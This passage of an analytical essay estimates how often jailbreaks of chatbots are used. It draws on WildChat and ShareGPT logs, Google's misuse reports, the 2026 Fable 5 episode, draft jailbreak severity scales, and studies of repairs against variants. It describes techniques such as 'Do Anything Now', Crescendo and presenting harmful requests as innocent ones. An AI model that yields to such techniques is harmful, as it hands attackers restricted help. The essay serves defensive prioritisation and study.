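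The choice of datasets is also a problem, though a less serious one than the toxicity label. Two of them come from hacking contests at the DEF CON security conference, where people had come to attack the models. Another, ShareGPT, comes from a site that encouraged people to post their "wildest" conversations. The contest data makes up only 3.5% of the pool, but it could account for much of the jailbreak total. If every contest conversation had a jailbreak label, the share in the rest of the pool would be 1.5%, and if none did, it would be 5.1%. Creo and colleagues read a sample and found that most contest conversations weren't jailbreak attempts, so the share is probably closer to 5.1%.

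Toxicity also varies widely between datasets. Using OpenAI's classifier, Zhao and colleagues flagged as toxic 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 0.16% in ShareGPT, and 3.08% in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million real conversations that also contains jailbreak attempts. An average across pooled datasets like these depends mainly on how many conversations each one contributes.

| Source | What counted | Share |
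|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages in WildChat that either of two classifiers flagged as toxic | 10.5% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations with a toxic user, whether or not the model's replies were toxic | 5.0% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations with both a toxic user and toxic replies | 1.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Occurrences of seven named jailbreaks in WildChat | 0.4% of turns, or 0.9% if each was a separate conversation |
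| Piet and colleagues | WildChat prompts that people confirmed as jailbreaks | 0.27% |

The figures for identifiable jailbreaks are all below 1%, and those for toxicity are all above 1%. The last figure should be higher than the one for the seven prompts, because it should include them and every other universal jailbreak, but the filter through Mistral probably missed many, and the two counts cover different periods. For people who used a free, anonymous chatbot in 2023, the evidence fits a combined share for all jailbreaks of somewhere between a few in a thousand and one in a hundred. A single newly disclosed jailbreak would normally have a much smaller share.

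Creo and colleagues also looked for changes over time, which they could do only with WildChat. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, but the toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023 and stayed lower. The fall had a Cliff's delta of −0.217, which means that, if there were no ties, a randomly chosen later reply would be less toxic than a randomly chosen earlier one about 61% of the time.

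Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to a model update, and Zhao and colleagues point to the one OpenAI released on 27 June. But the update may not have fixed any jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues ran the main jailbreak families against the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate barely changed (69% and 67%). The newer model may instead have responded more mildly to crude users.

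Users kept sending toxic messages at about the same rate after the replies became less toxic, which is perhaps more useful for a developer to know. If jailbreak users behave the same way, a log that counts attempts could show little decline even after an effective fix. This is modest evidence, though, because toxic messages are a poor proxy for jailbreak attempts and the site's users changed over the year.

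### Whether people copy elaborate techniques

Creo and colleagues' main finding is that jailbreaks in real conversations are no more complex than ordinary messages. They compared a sample of 103,981 conversations on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how compressible the text is. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed more than a negligible difference. The largest difference was in length, between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations (Cliff's delta of 0.20). They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and warn that researchers could change this by publishing more sophisticated attacks for laypeople to copy.

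If that were right, a developer could expect few people to take up an elaborate technique from a research paper. But the toxicity labels undermine this finding as well. Suppose that only 10% of the conversations labelled as jailbreaks contain a deliberate technique, and that these are *always* longer than normal conversations, while the other 90% are just ordinary rudeness. The delta for length would then be

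0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10

Creo and colleagues treat anything below 0.15 as negligible, so they would have reported no meaningful difference even though every real jailbreak was longer. The method also misses jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request well, because they don't look toxic and end up in the normal group.

In the collection by Shen and colleagues, prompts shared as jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), one and a half times the length of other shared prompts, and they grew longer over the year. The most elaborate large family of jailbreaks averaged 934 tokens and combined several methods of persuasion, while the family built around "Do Anything Now" averaged 426. About the same number of accounts shared each family (40 and 39), so the extra length doesn't seem to have deterred people.

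This makes sense for text that people copy, because pasting 900 words is as easy as pasting 40, however much work went into writing them. A jailbreak's complexity is a real obstacle only if each user has to do part of the work, for instance by running a program to generate a new prompt or by adapting to the model's replies over many turns. Piet and colleagues left machine-generated attacks out of their dataset because they consider them less common, costly to use and dependent on expertise. That is plausible, but they assumed it rather than measured it.

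Even people who set out to break a model often use simple methods. In the red-teaming contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the technique participants most often used alone was presenting a harmful request as part of something innocent. Thirty-six participants used it by itself, and it was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. Most attempts, however, combined several techniques.

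The chat data therefore gives no good reason to assume that people are less likely to use a jailbreak because it is elaborate, if its finder publishes it as ready-made text. That assumption is reasonable for a technique that requires programming or skill from each user, but it is based on the effort required and not on observed use.

### What AI companies report about malicious users

Most people in the public datasets seem to have wanted erotica or entertainment. OpenAI's classifier labeled 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual. Spies and criminals are rarer but more worrying, and the best evidence about them comes from companies that investigate accounts on their own services.

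Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers government-backed hackers and propagandists who used the company's Gemini chatbot. It describes their jailbreak attempts as basic and based on publicly available prompts. According to Computer Weekly, Google saw only a "handful" of cases, all low-effort. In one, a government-backed group pasted in public jailbreak prompts and added basic coding instructions. Gemini wrote a harmless-sounding script that converts data from one format to another, but refused when the group asked for the same script in a different programming language.

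TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries misused the chatbot, mainly for security research, coding help and writing content to influence people online. This is one of the few documented cases of serious attackers adopting published jailbreaks, and it suggests that the jailbreaks didn't help them much. The groups also failed to find any new techniques. They could apparently get most of what they wanted through plain requests, since a model will normally debug a program or translate a paragraph without being told the purpose.

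This handful of cases can't be turned into a rate, because Google doesn't say how many of these users could have tried a jailbreak. Its investigators would also recognise a copied public prompt more easily than a new technique or a convincing false pretext, which may partly explain the finding that attackers relied on public prompts. The finding is better evidence that some attackers copy published jailbreaks than that attackers never write their own.

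Google's later reports describe a rapid increase in misuse. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs, in some cases to change its own behaviour. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards using AI models on an industrial scale. But more misuse may not mean more jailbreaking, because attackers can get phishing messages and ordinary code from a model that works as intended, or use a model with weaker safeguards.

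In its February update, Google (2026) said it hadn't observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, usually government-backed hackers). If "direct attacks" includes jailbreaks, few or none of these groups used them in the months covered. But the phrase may refer only to attempts to break into the systems or copy the models, because Google contrasts such attacks with private companies' frequent attempts to extract a model's abilities by querying it.

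Research on ordinary cybercriminals also suggests limited demand for jailbreaks. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals who use AI mostly use mainstream products rather than tools made for crime, and that safeguards are having a real effect. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts already met their needs. They also think people have overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors, because newcomers join these forums partly for company and a sense of belonging.

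These forums don't represent government hackers or organised crime groups, which Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out, and what people post may differ from what they do. But the findings help explain how an effective, easily found jailbreak could still attract few criminals, since would-be intruders who already have a working script don't need to persuade a chatbot to write one.

No one can yet infer jailbreak use from the damage attackers do, either. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, notes that incidents confirm that attackers use AI agents, but that no source attributes a measurable share of intrusions to those agents. Attacks that depended on a jailbroken agent would be only part of that unmeasured share.

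### Following one jailbreak from publication to repair

The ideal study would search a provider's logs for each jailbreak on a list of disclosed ones, and count its users every day from publication until well after the provider fixed it. No published study appears to have done this. Piet and colleagues write that testing on providers' own traffic would be the most accurate way to measure how jailbreaks change, but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible. Providers, though, can search their own logs for as long as they keep them.

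In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic had the logs needed to count how many people used the technique, but it hasn't published a count. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company requires 30 days' retention of customer data for this model, partly to research jailbreaks. Anthropic says a new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but this is a rate per attempt, like a red team's, so it doesn't show how many people used the technique.

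Even a full count would reveal little about adoption in this case. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it for everyone on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with the new classifier, so the public had at most three days to use the technique before the repair. People also had little reason to use it, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which software defenders ask for every day, so Anthropic would have struggled to tell an attacker from a customer even with complete logs.

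Anthropic also said in its statement that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak that led to harm. That is mildly reassuring, but the model had been public for only three days, and the people who report jailbreaks to a company are not usually the ones who use them to do harm.

Log retention periods will limit future studies too. In VulnCheck's data, the median delay between a software flaw's publication and the first evidence of attack was 80 days. If some jailbreaks take that long to come into use, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will have to count uses as they happen.

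Without logs, Piet and colleagues simulated daily use from the popularity of prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on whether jailbreaks worked. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site's data from 2023, covering 76 jailbreaks, and assumed two types of user. Novices choose a jailbreak in proportion to its net votes *v*, while experienced users choose in proportion to how fast its votes are rising, d*v*/d*t*. On any day, the chance that a user picks jailbreak *i* out of *m* is

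*φ*ᵢ / (*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₘ)

where *φ* is *v* for a novice and d*v*/d*t* for an experienced user, with negative values set to zero. Half of the simulated choices come from each type.

Piet and colleagues combined the simulated choices with the prompts they had kept from the collection by Shen and colleagues. They found that a detector trained on the first month's jailbreaks missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly, which would mean most users keep to familiar types of prompt. But this result is partly built into the simulation, because an old jailbreak keeps its votes, so novices keep choosing it. The simulation also can't show how fast a jailbreak catches on, since each one enters only on the day its net votes peaked.

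A better substitute would be to search WildChat, which records when each conversation took place, for the 131 families from Shen and colleagues. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a tool that displays known jailbreak prompts alongside WildChat conversations. An expert who tried it found a prompt that shared many keywords with known jailbreaks but no long passages, which suggested a new variant. Any count would have to include such variants, because a search for exact copies would miss them, and use would seem to end whenever people changed the wording.

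Such a study could estimate how many of the families people used and how unevenly they used them. It would be much less informative about timing, because nine of the 11 large families were circulating before WildChat opened on 9 April 2023, so their first weeks of use are missing. It also could not show whether people who stopped using a jailbreak had given up or moved to another chatbot.

WildChat is also too small to rule out rare use. If a jailbreak never appears in a random sample of *N* conversations, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its true share is about 3/*N*. For WildChat, that is 3 / 1,039,785, or about 2.9 in a million. Even if WildChat's users were typical, a jailbreak absent from WildChat could appear in up to about 2,900 conversations a month on a service with a billion monthly conversations.

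## Judging whether attackers will adopt a given jailbreak

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of EPSS, so a developer has to start from a base rate and adjust it for the specific technique. The adjustment depends mainly on how much work the jailbreak takes, who can try it, how many tasks it enables, how likely its users are to be caught, and what it offers over other tools. A jailbreak is more attractive than a typical software flaw in some of these respects and less attractive in others, so the adjustment can raise or lower the rate.

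### Attackers who keep what works

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) argues that most attackers exploit far fewer flaws than they could, although security teams often plan as if attackers will exploit every one. Writing an exploit takes a lot of work up front, so an attacker who already has one that works benefits from putting off writing another. The model predicts that attackers who go after many targets will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to attack, and be slow to develop exploits for new ones. A large record of real attacks matched these predictions.

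A simple inequality, much cruder than the paper's model, captures the choice an attacker faces. Let *g* be the value that a new technique adds to each use, compared with the tool the attacker has now. Let *r* be the expected loss per use from being caught, *k* the number of planned uses, and *C* the one-off cost of finding and learning the technique. Switching is worthwhile if

*k*(*g* − *r*) > *C*

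In a hypothetical case, a fraudster plans 20 phishing campaigns and already gets usable text from a model with weak safeguards. A jailbroken frontier model would write slightly better text, worth an extra $5 per campaign, and learning the jailbreak would take an evening that the fraudster values at $60. The total gain is 20 × $5 = $100, which exceeds $60, so the fraudster switches. But if each campaign also carries a 1% chance of losing a $300 account, the expected loss per campaign, *r*, is $3. The gain falls to 20 × ($5 − $3) = $40, so the fraudster keeps the old tool even though the jailbreak works.

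In the work-averse model, attackers delay because *C* is large. *C* is small for a jailbreak written in ordinary language, so the model gives more reason to expect that attackers will be selective than that they will be slow to adopt. The model also suggests that a new jailbreak should spread more easily soon after developers have blocked a popular older one, because for people whose jailbreak has just stopped working, *g* is the full value of the new one's output.

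### Effort before and after the jailbreak works

The clearest reason to expect attackers to adopt jailbreaks more often than ordinary CVEs is that a finished prompt is easy to copy, but not all jailbreaks come as finished prompts. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft identified, in which a series of harmless-looking questions steers a model towards restricted content. Microsoft said Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. However, the user has to write suitable questions for each new goal.

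Attackers depend less on any particular published technique when a model is easier to break, and they may not need a disclosed jailbreak for weakly protected models. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), explains that its testers wrote software to combine more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Random combinations, with no human guidance, produced 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with some programming skill could do the same and find a jailbreak that no developer knows about.

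Misusing a jailbreak also takes work after the model answers. A software exploit usually gets the attacker something on the victim's machine, such as a password file or control of the system. A jailbroken chatbot produces text or code, and the user still has to commit the crime. Kumari similarly points out that a successful jailbreak doesn't automatically mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data. For a would-be poisoner, getting the model to answer may be the easiest step. *C* should include this later work, which makes serious use of a jailbreak less likely than the ease of copying a prompt would suggest.

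This difference shrinks when the model can act on its own. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the same technique poses a categorically different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems. A jailbreak of such an agent is closer to a software exploit, because the agent can carry out the attack itself.

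### Many possible users, few with a serious purpose

Anyone with an account can paste a jailbreak prompt, while few people can write a software exploit. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people when it objected to the model's suspension in June 2026. With that many users, someone is likely to try almost any jailbreak that becomes widely known, if only out of curiosity.

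Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 200,000 users who enjoy testing its limits and 2,000 who want help with a computer crime. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hearing about a certain jailbreak and trying it. The expected number of users is 20 among the curious and 0.2 among the criminals. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one person in a group tries it is about

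1 − *e*^(−*m*)

where *m* is the expected number. That is practically 100% for the curious and 18% for the criminals. In reality people hear about jailbreaks from each other, so their decisions are linked. For the same expected number of users, this makes it more likely both that nobody uses the jailbreak and that a crowd does.

A developer that counts any use by outsiders should therefore raise a software base rate considerably for a well-publicised jailbreak of a popular service. If it counts only use for serious crime, the large number of potential users is a much weaker reason to raise the rate, because most of the additional people don't intend to commit serious crimes.

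A jailbreak that works on more tasks appeals to more of these groups, but even a "universal" jailbreak may not work across domains. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so one that is universal for chemical weapons may be useless to a hacker. FAR.AI's experts did find that the attacks they designed were much more likely than random ones to work in at least three domains. In WildChat, the general-purpose "Do Anything Now" prompt reached more than twice as many addresses as the erotic prompt, which fits the idea that breadth attracts users, although its fame could also explain the difference.

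A universal jailbreak is also less likely to be adopted when the model has many others. FAR.AI found 448 distinct ones for Grok 4.5, and a user needs only one. If everybody who wanted to jailbreak Grok settled on the same ten, then 10 / 448, or 2.2%, would be adopted, however many people used them. We would expect this from work-averse attackers, who mostly stick to one flaw per version of a program. If a model has only one known universal jailbreak, anyone who wants to break that model has to use it, so that jailbreak should be much more likely to be adopted.

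### The risk of being caught

An intruder who attacks a company's server can route traffic through other people's machines, and the victim may keep poor records. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model does it on the developer's computers, usually while signed in to an account. Anthropic said its approach to Fable 5 combined safeguards with monitoring meant to detect successful attacks quickly and shut them down. It keeps customer data for 30 days, which gives investigators time to review a suspicious account's conversations.

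This should put off people with something to lose, such as a paid account linked to their name or an operation that depends on staying hidden. It matters much less to someone with a stolen or throwaway account, and not at all to someone running a downloaded model at home.

Strict safeguards may also make individual attempts less conspicuous. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so ordinary programmers get blocked too, and a single blocked request is weak evidence of bad intent. An attacker who makes one or two attempts can blend in with these programmers, but one who needs fifty probably can't. The risk of being caught is therefore likely to reduce the use of unreliable jailbreaks more than the use of those that work the first time.

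### What the user gains over other tools

A serious attacker will probably care most about whether the jailbreak provides anything that isn't easier to get elsewhere. A flaw in a company's remote-access software provides a way into that company, and a flaw in a product the company doesn't use can't replace it. A jailbreak's output is easier to replace, because working malicious code is equally useful whether it comes from a jailbroken frontier model, a weaker model that never refused, or a forum. FAR.AI wrote in a press release that an attacker refused by one model "can simply move to the next one".

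A jailbreak of a well-protected model is therefore valuable to attackers mainly if that model can do something that less protected models can't. If it can, attackers have good reason to put some effort into using the jailbreak. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about whether the model had such a capability.

### The Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that removed those safeguards completely would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

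The technique that Amazon researchers reported got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export-control order on 12 June, citing national security. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension.

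In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and the company's own Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. An attacker who wanted these results could have used any of at least eight other models, so *g* was close to zero.

Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. In its statement on the day of the order, it argued that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a commercial model. It said that applying that standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of frontier models.

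US officials evidently saw more danger, but Anthropic says the officials' letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that they had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, the government reasoned that if people can jailbreak a frontier model into producing offensive cyber capabilities, those capabilities threaten national security in the wrong hands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also regard narrow jailbreaks in high-risk domains as dangerous. They cite the shutdown of Fable 5, which is evidence of how seriously officials took the jailbreak but not of how dangerous it was.

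Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. A stronger argument for the officials' position is that the same request might have uncovered much harder flaws if someone had used it on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities. That would answer the worry if the company had tried the technique on difficult targets, but the tests it describes all concern the vulnerabilities in the report.

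The exploit demonstration is also hard to call routine. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentions only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. After restoring the model, Anthropic published a list of cyber behaviours that puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5 is supposed to block. Still, an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write adds very little to what an attacker could already do.

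Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the finding ordinary, and it supplied most of the detailed public evidence. But outsiders can test the models in its comparison, and the comparison is persuasive on the narrow question of adoption. The officials had to consider a different question, whether the technique could do more than the report showed. They could reasonably worry about that and still doubt that many attackers would adopt it as reported.

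### Two draft rating schemes

Anthropic said the episode showed the need for a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. In July 2026 it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four axes, and the sum determines its provisional level.

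The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework has a very similar structure, scoring each of four dimensions from zero to three. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it before then.

| What is rated | Anthropic's CJS draft | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | *Capability gain*: 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | *Capability gain*: 3 for abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
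| Range of tasks | *Breadth of capability gain*: 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability, more for wider use | *Capability scope*: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of use once known | *Ease of weaponization*: more points the less effort and prompting skill it takes | *Ease of deployment*: 0 if experts must guide it, 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
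| Ease of obtaining it | *Discoverability*: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret, full points if it is public | *Ease of discovery*: 0 if it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Effect of zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | The low score limits the overall rating |

The Forum adds its severity score (capability gain and scope) to its likelihood score (ease of deployment and discovery) to get a rating from low to critical. Anthropic says its corresponding axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem. This is much the same as likelihood, though Anthropic doesn't use that word for them.

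Anthropic's draft scores jailbreaks on both capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization, which concerns skill with AI models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but helps an expert hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. If only an expert can sort its good answers from its bad ones, it scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker still has to provide the expertise.

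Both schemes measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given attackers a great deal. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model used to knock a website offline. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak would earn points only if it produced a better attack than the ones for sale.

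The two schemes appear to handle scores above zero differently. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores, so easy access can't turn a trivial gain into a top rating. Anthropic's draft adds the points from the other three axes to any capability gain score above zero. Assessors can raise this total but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous in itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

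Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples from both ends of Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

### Scoring the Fable 5 finding

According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do everything that the technique in Amazon's report achieved. The technique's capability gain is therefore zero, which ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0.

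Now suppose a cautious official gives the technique one point because the same request might find harder flaws in other code. The other three axes then count, and the technique scores well on all of them. It is broad because one can ask a model to review almost any codebase, although finding and demonstrating flaws is only one part of hacking. It takes hardly any prompting skill. Its discoverability score might have started low, when only a few people had seen Amazon's report, but Anthropic gives full points to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. Asking a model to read code and fix its flaws surely qualifies, and Anthropic itself described the method in its statement.

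One extra point for capability gain would therefore raise the total by much more than one. The draft scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, because the two sides mainly disagreed about capability gain. But it would have shown both sides that the next step was to test whether the technique could find flaws that other models couldn't.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, as it would if software vendors controlled the scoring of their own flaws. It suggests that an independent body run the scale, most naturally the AI scoring project of OWASP, a software security organisation. The author discloses being a founding member of that project, but the criticism is sound, especially for capability gain, where a company can reduce the rating to zero by showing that a competitor's model does the same thing.

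### Whether likelihood points predict use

Experts chose these dimensions and their points without fitting them to records of use, so nobody knows whether moving up one step in ease of discovery raises the chance of use by 10% or tenfold. CVSS was developed in a similar way, and it is only slightly better than chance at picking out the flaws that attackers exploit. The problem is how the points were set rather than the adding, since the first version of EPSS also added up points but used weights fitted to observed exploitation.

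Anyone can look up the wording of a fully published jailbreak, so all such jailbreaks get the maximum score for ease of discovery. The score therefore can't help predict which of them people will use. It is still useful for separating them from disclosed jailbreaks whose finders withhold the details, much as the existence of public exploit code separates some software flaws from others.

The overall ratings are even less suitable for forecasting how often people will use a jailbreak, because a technique with no capability gain gets the lowest rating however many people use it. In the chat logs, the best-known jailbreaks were popular although much of what people wanted from them was erotica or entertainment, which is no use to an attacker. Both schemes cover only cyberattacks, so they wouldn't rate those prompts, but the same could happen with hacking. If thousands of beginners used a jailbreak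 to get a script that is already common in tutorials, it would be rated CJS-0 even if it were the most used jailbreak of the year. To forecast use of any kind, a developer should look at ease of use and discovery separately from the overall rating.

Capability gain is more likely to help predict use by serious attackers, who have other tools to compare with the jailbreak. Even for them, both schemes omit conditions that affect adoption, such as how many people want the output, how likely they are to be caught, and how many other jailbreaks work on the same model. Two jailbreaks could have identical scores even if one is the only jailbreak that works on a model and the other is one of 448.

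Both schemes are meant to help people prioritise fixes, not to predict which jailbreaks attackers will use. Anthropic wants a common standard so that developers can decide which findings to deal with first and describe a jailbreak's severity to governments in consistent terms. It acknowledges that any scoring method will be imperfect. Kumari similarly says the Forum aims to help organisations identify the most serious weaknesses and prioritise fixes. A rating can do this well without predicting use. For example, a jailbreak that could help somebody shut down a power grid deserves an urgent response even if there is only a 1% chance that anyone will use it.

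This is a good defence of the severity scores, but it is less convincing for the likelihood scores, which are supposed to reflect how easily or quickly a jailbreak could cause trouble and so should have some relationship to what later happens. People also tend to use scores for more than their designers intended. According to Resilient Cyber, CVSS was valuable as a common language, but the US government and much of industry came to set patching deadlines by it. CISA has since replaced that approach for federal agencies with SSVC, a decision procedure that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic already plans to use its scale to calibrate its own responses.

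The likelihood scores could still become a forecast if developers recorded them for each jailbreak on the day of disclosure and later compared them with the number of people who used it. Changing the scores after disclosure would spoil the test, because a jailbreak that had spread widely would look easy to discover in hindsight.

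## What happens to a jailbreak after repair

Attacks on a software flaw can continue for years after the patch, largely because owners are slow to install it. Part of the delay occurs before the patch is available to them. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Linux flaws that also affect Android phones, measured how long fixes took to get from the Linux project into Google's software. The median was 21.5 days for the monthly versions of Android's kernel, the core of the operating system, and 181 days for releases for Google's Pixel phones. The Pixel figure comes from only eight cases, but seven were still unpatched after 90 days.

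A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so a new classifier can protect every user as soon as the developer switches it on, without passing through such a chain of suppliers and owners. Successful use of a jailbreak should therefore fall faster after a repair than successful attacks on a software flaw do after a patch.

Developers give up part of this advantage when they offer several dated versions of a model at once. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which compares successive GPT models, reports that the default version of GPT-4 was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than a later one, so customers who hadn't chosen a version were more exposed. They were like owners of unpatched machines, except that a developer can withdraw an old version or put a new classifier in front of it.

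A correct software patch removes the flaw, so the old exploit always fails. A jailbreak repair only lowers the chance that the model will answer, perhaps by a lot for the reported wording and by much less for a reworded version. Software patches can also be incomplete. *X.js* (2026), a test collection of flaws in Node.js packages, found 94 advisories for which the demonstration attack still worked on the version listed as fixed. Some of these advisories may just name the wrong version, but two packages, each with over 500,000 downloads a week, were still vulnerable in their latest release. *P2Patch* (2026) tested automated repairs, and about two runs in five turned up another way to exploit the same flaw after the repair had passed its own checks.

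A tester can usually find out whether an exploit works on a patched program by running it a few times, but would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that a jailbreak's success rate on a model is below 1%.

### Attempts, successes and useful output

Use of a jailbreak can decline because fewer people try it, because it works less often, or because its output is worth less. If *A* is the number of attempts in a month, *s* the share that succeed, and *u* the value of a successful answer compared with what the model would give without safeguards, then

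useful output = *A* × *s* × *u*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try a jailbreak 1,000 times a month, it works 60% of the time, and each success provides 90% of the value of an unrestricted answer. The useful output is then equivalent to 540 unrestricted answers a month. After a repair, people try it 800 times a month and it works 3% of the time. If each success is still worth 90%, the useful output is equivalent to about 22 unrestricted answers. Attempts have fallen by 20% and useful output by 96%.

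A repair acts directly on *s*. Its effect on *A* depends on how people react, and there is little evidence about that beyond WildChat, where users kept sending toxic messages at about the same rate after the replies became milder in June 2023. A successful repair could even increase the number of logged attempts, because someone who used to succeed at once may now try ten rewordings before giving up.

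### The Fable 5 repair

The repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 is one of the few recent cases with a published figure. Anthropic claims that its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. If that is right, the repair reduced both *s* and *u*.

The 99% applies only to the specific technique in the report. Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions and doesn't say how many attempts it tested. It says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment is reassuring about the model as a whole, but it doesn't measure how well the new classifier handles variants.

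The repair also made the model less useful for legitimate work, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic doesn't say how many more requests the classifier blocks, but even a small increase could affect many people. If one coding request in 10,000 were malicious and the classifier blocked an extra 0.5% of the harmless ones, it would block about 50 harmless requests for every malicious one it could stop. Anthropic plans to refine the classifier to reduce these errors, but a more permissive version might let some variants of the jailbreak through again.

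When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, someone who uses the technique today may get much the same result. Successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 would then fall by 99% with hardly any change in what people obtain. A block rate is therefore a poor measure of harm prevented, although the outcome is tolerable here because the output was of little use to attackers.

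### Protection against variants

The best evidence on how well a repair covers variants of a jailbreak comes from an experiment on older models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six known jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind an AI filter that checked incoming messages. They started with one successful example of each strategy and had another model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. They then trained the filter on the examples, the imitations and a set of harmless messages.

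The success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind, and by 93.6% on variants that the defence had not seen, such as the same strategy with a different encoding. Much of this drop came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 12% when the filter learned from the original examples alone and 1.3% with all the imitations. A simpler defence, which searched messages for telltale text patterns, also did well against new attacks of the same kind but much worse against variants.

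A 15-fold reduction is large, but it leaves room for a persistent user. If a jailbreak and its variant each worked half the time before the repair, the original would now work 0.2% of the time and the variant 3.2%. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰ ≈ 4%

for the original and

1 − (1 − 0.032)²⁰ ≈ 48%

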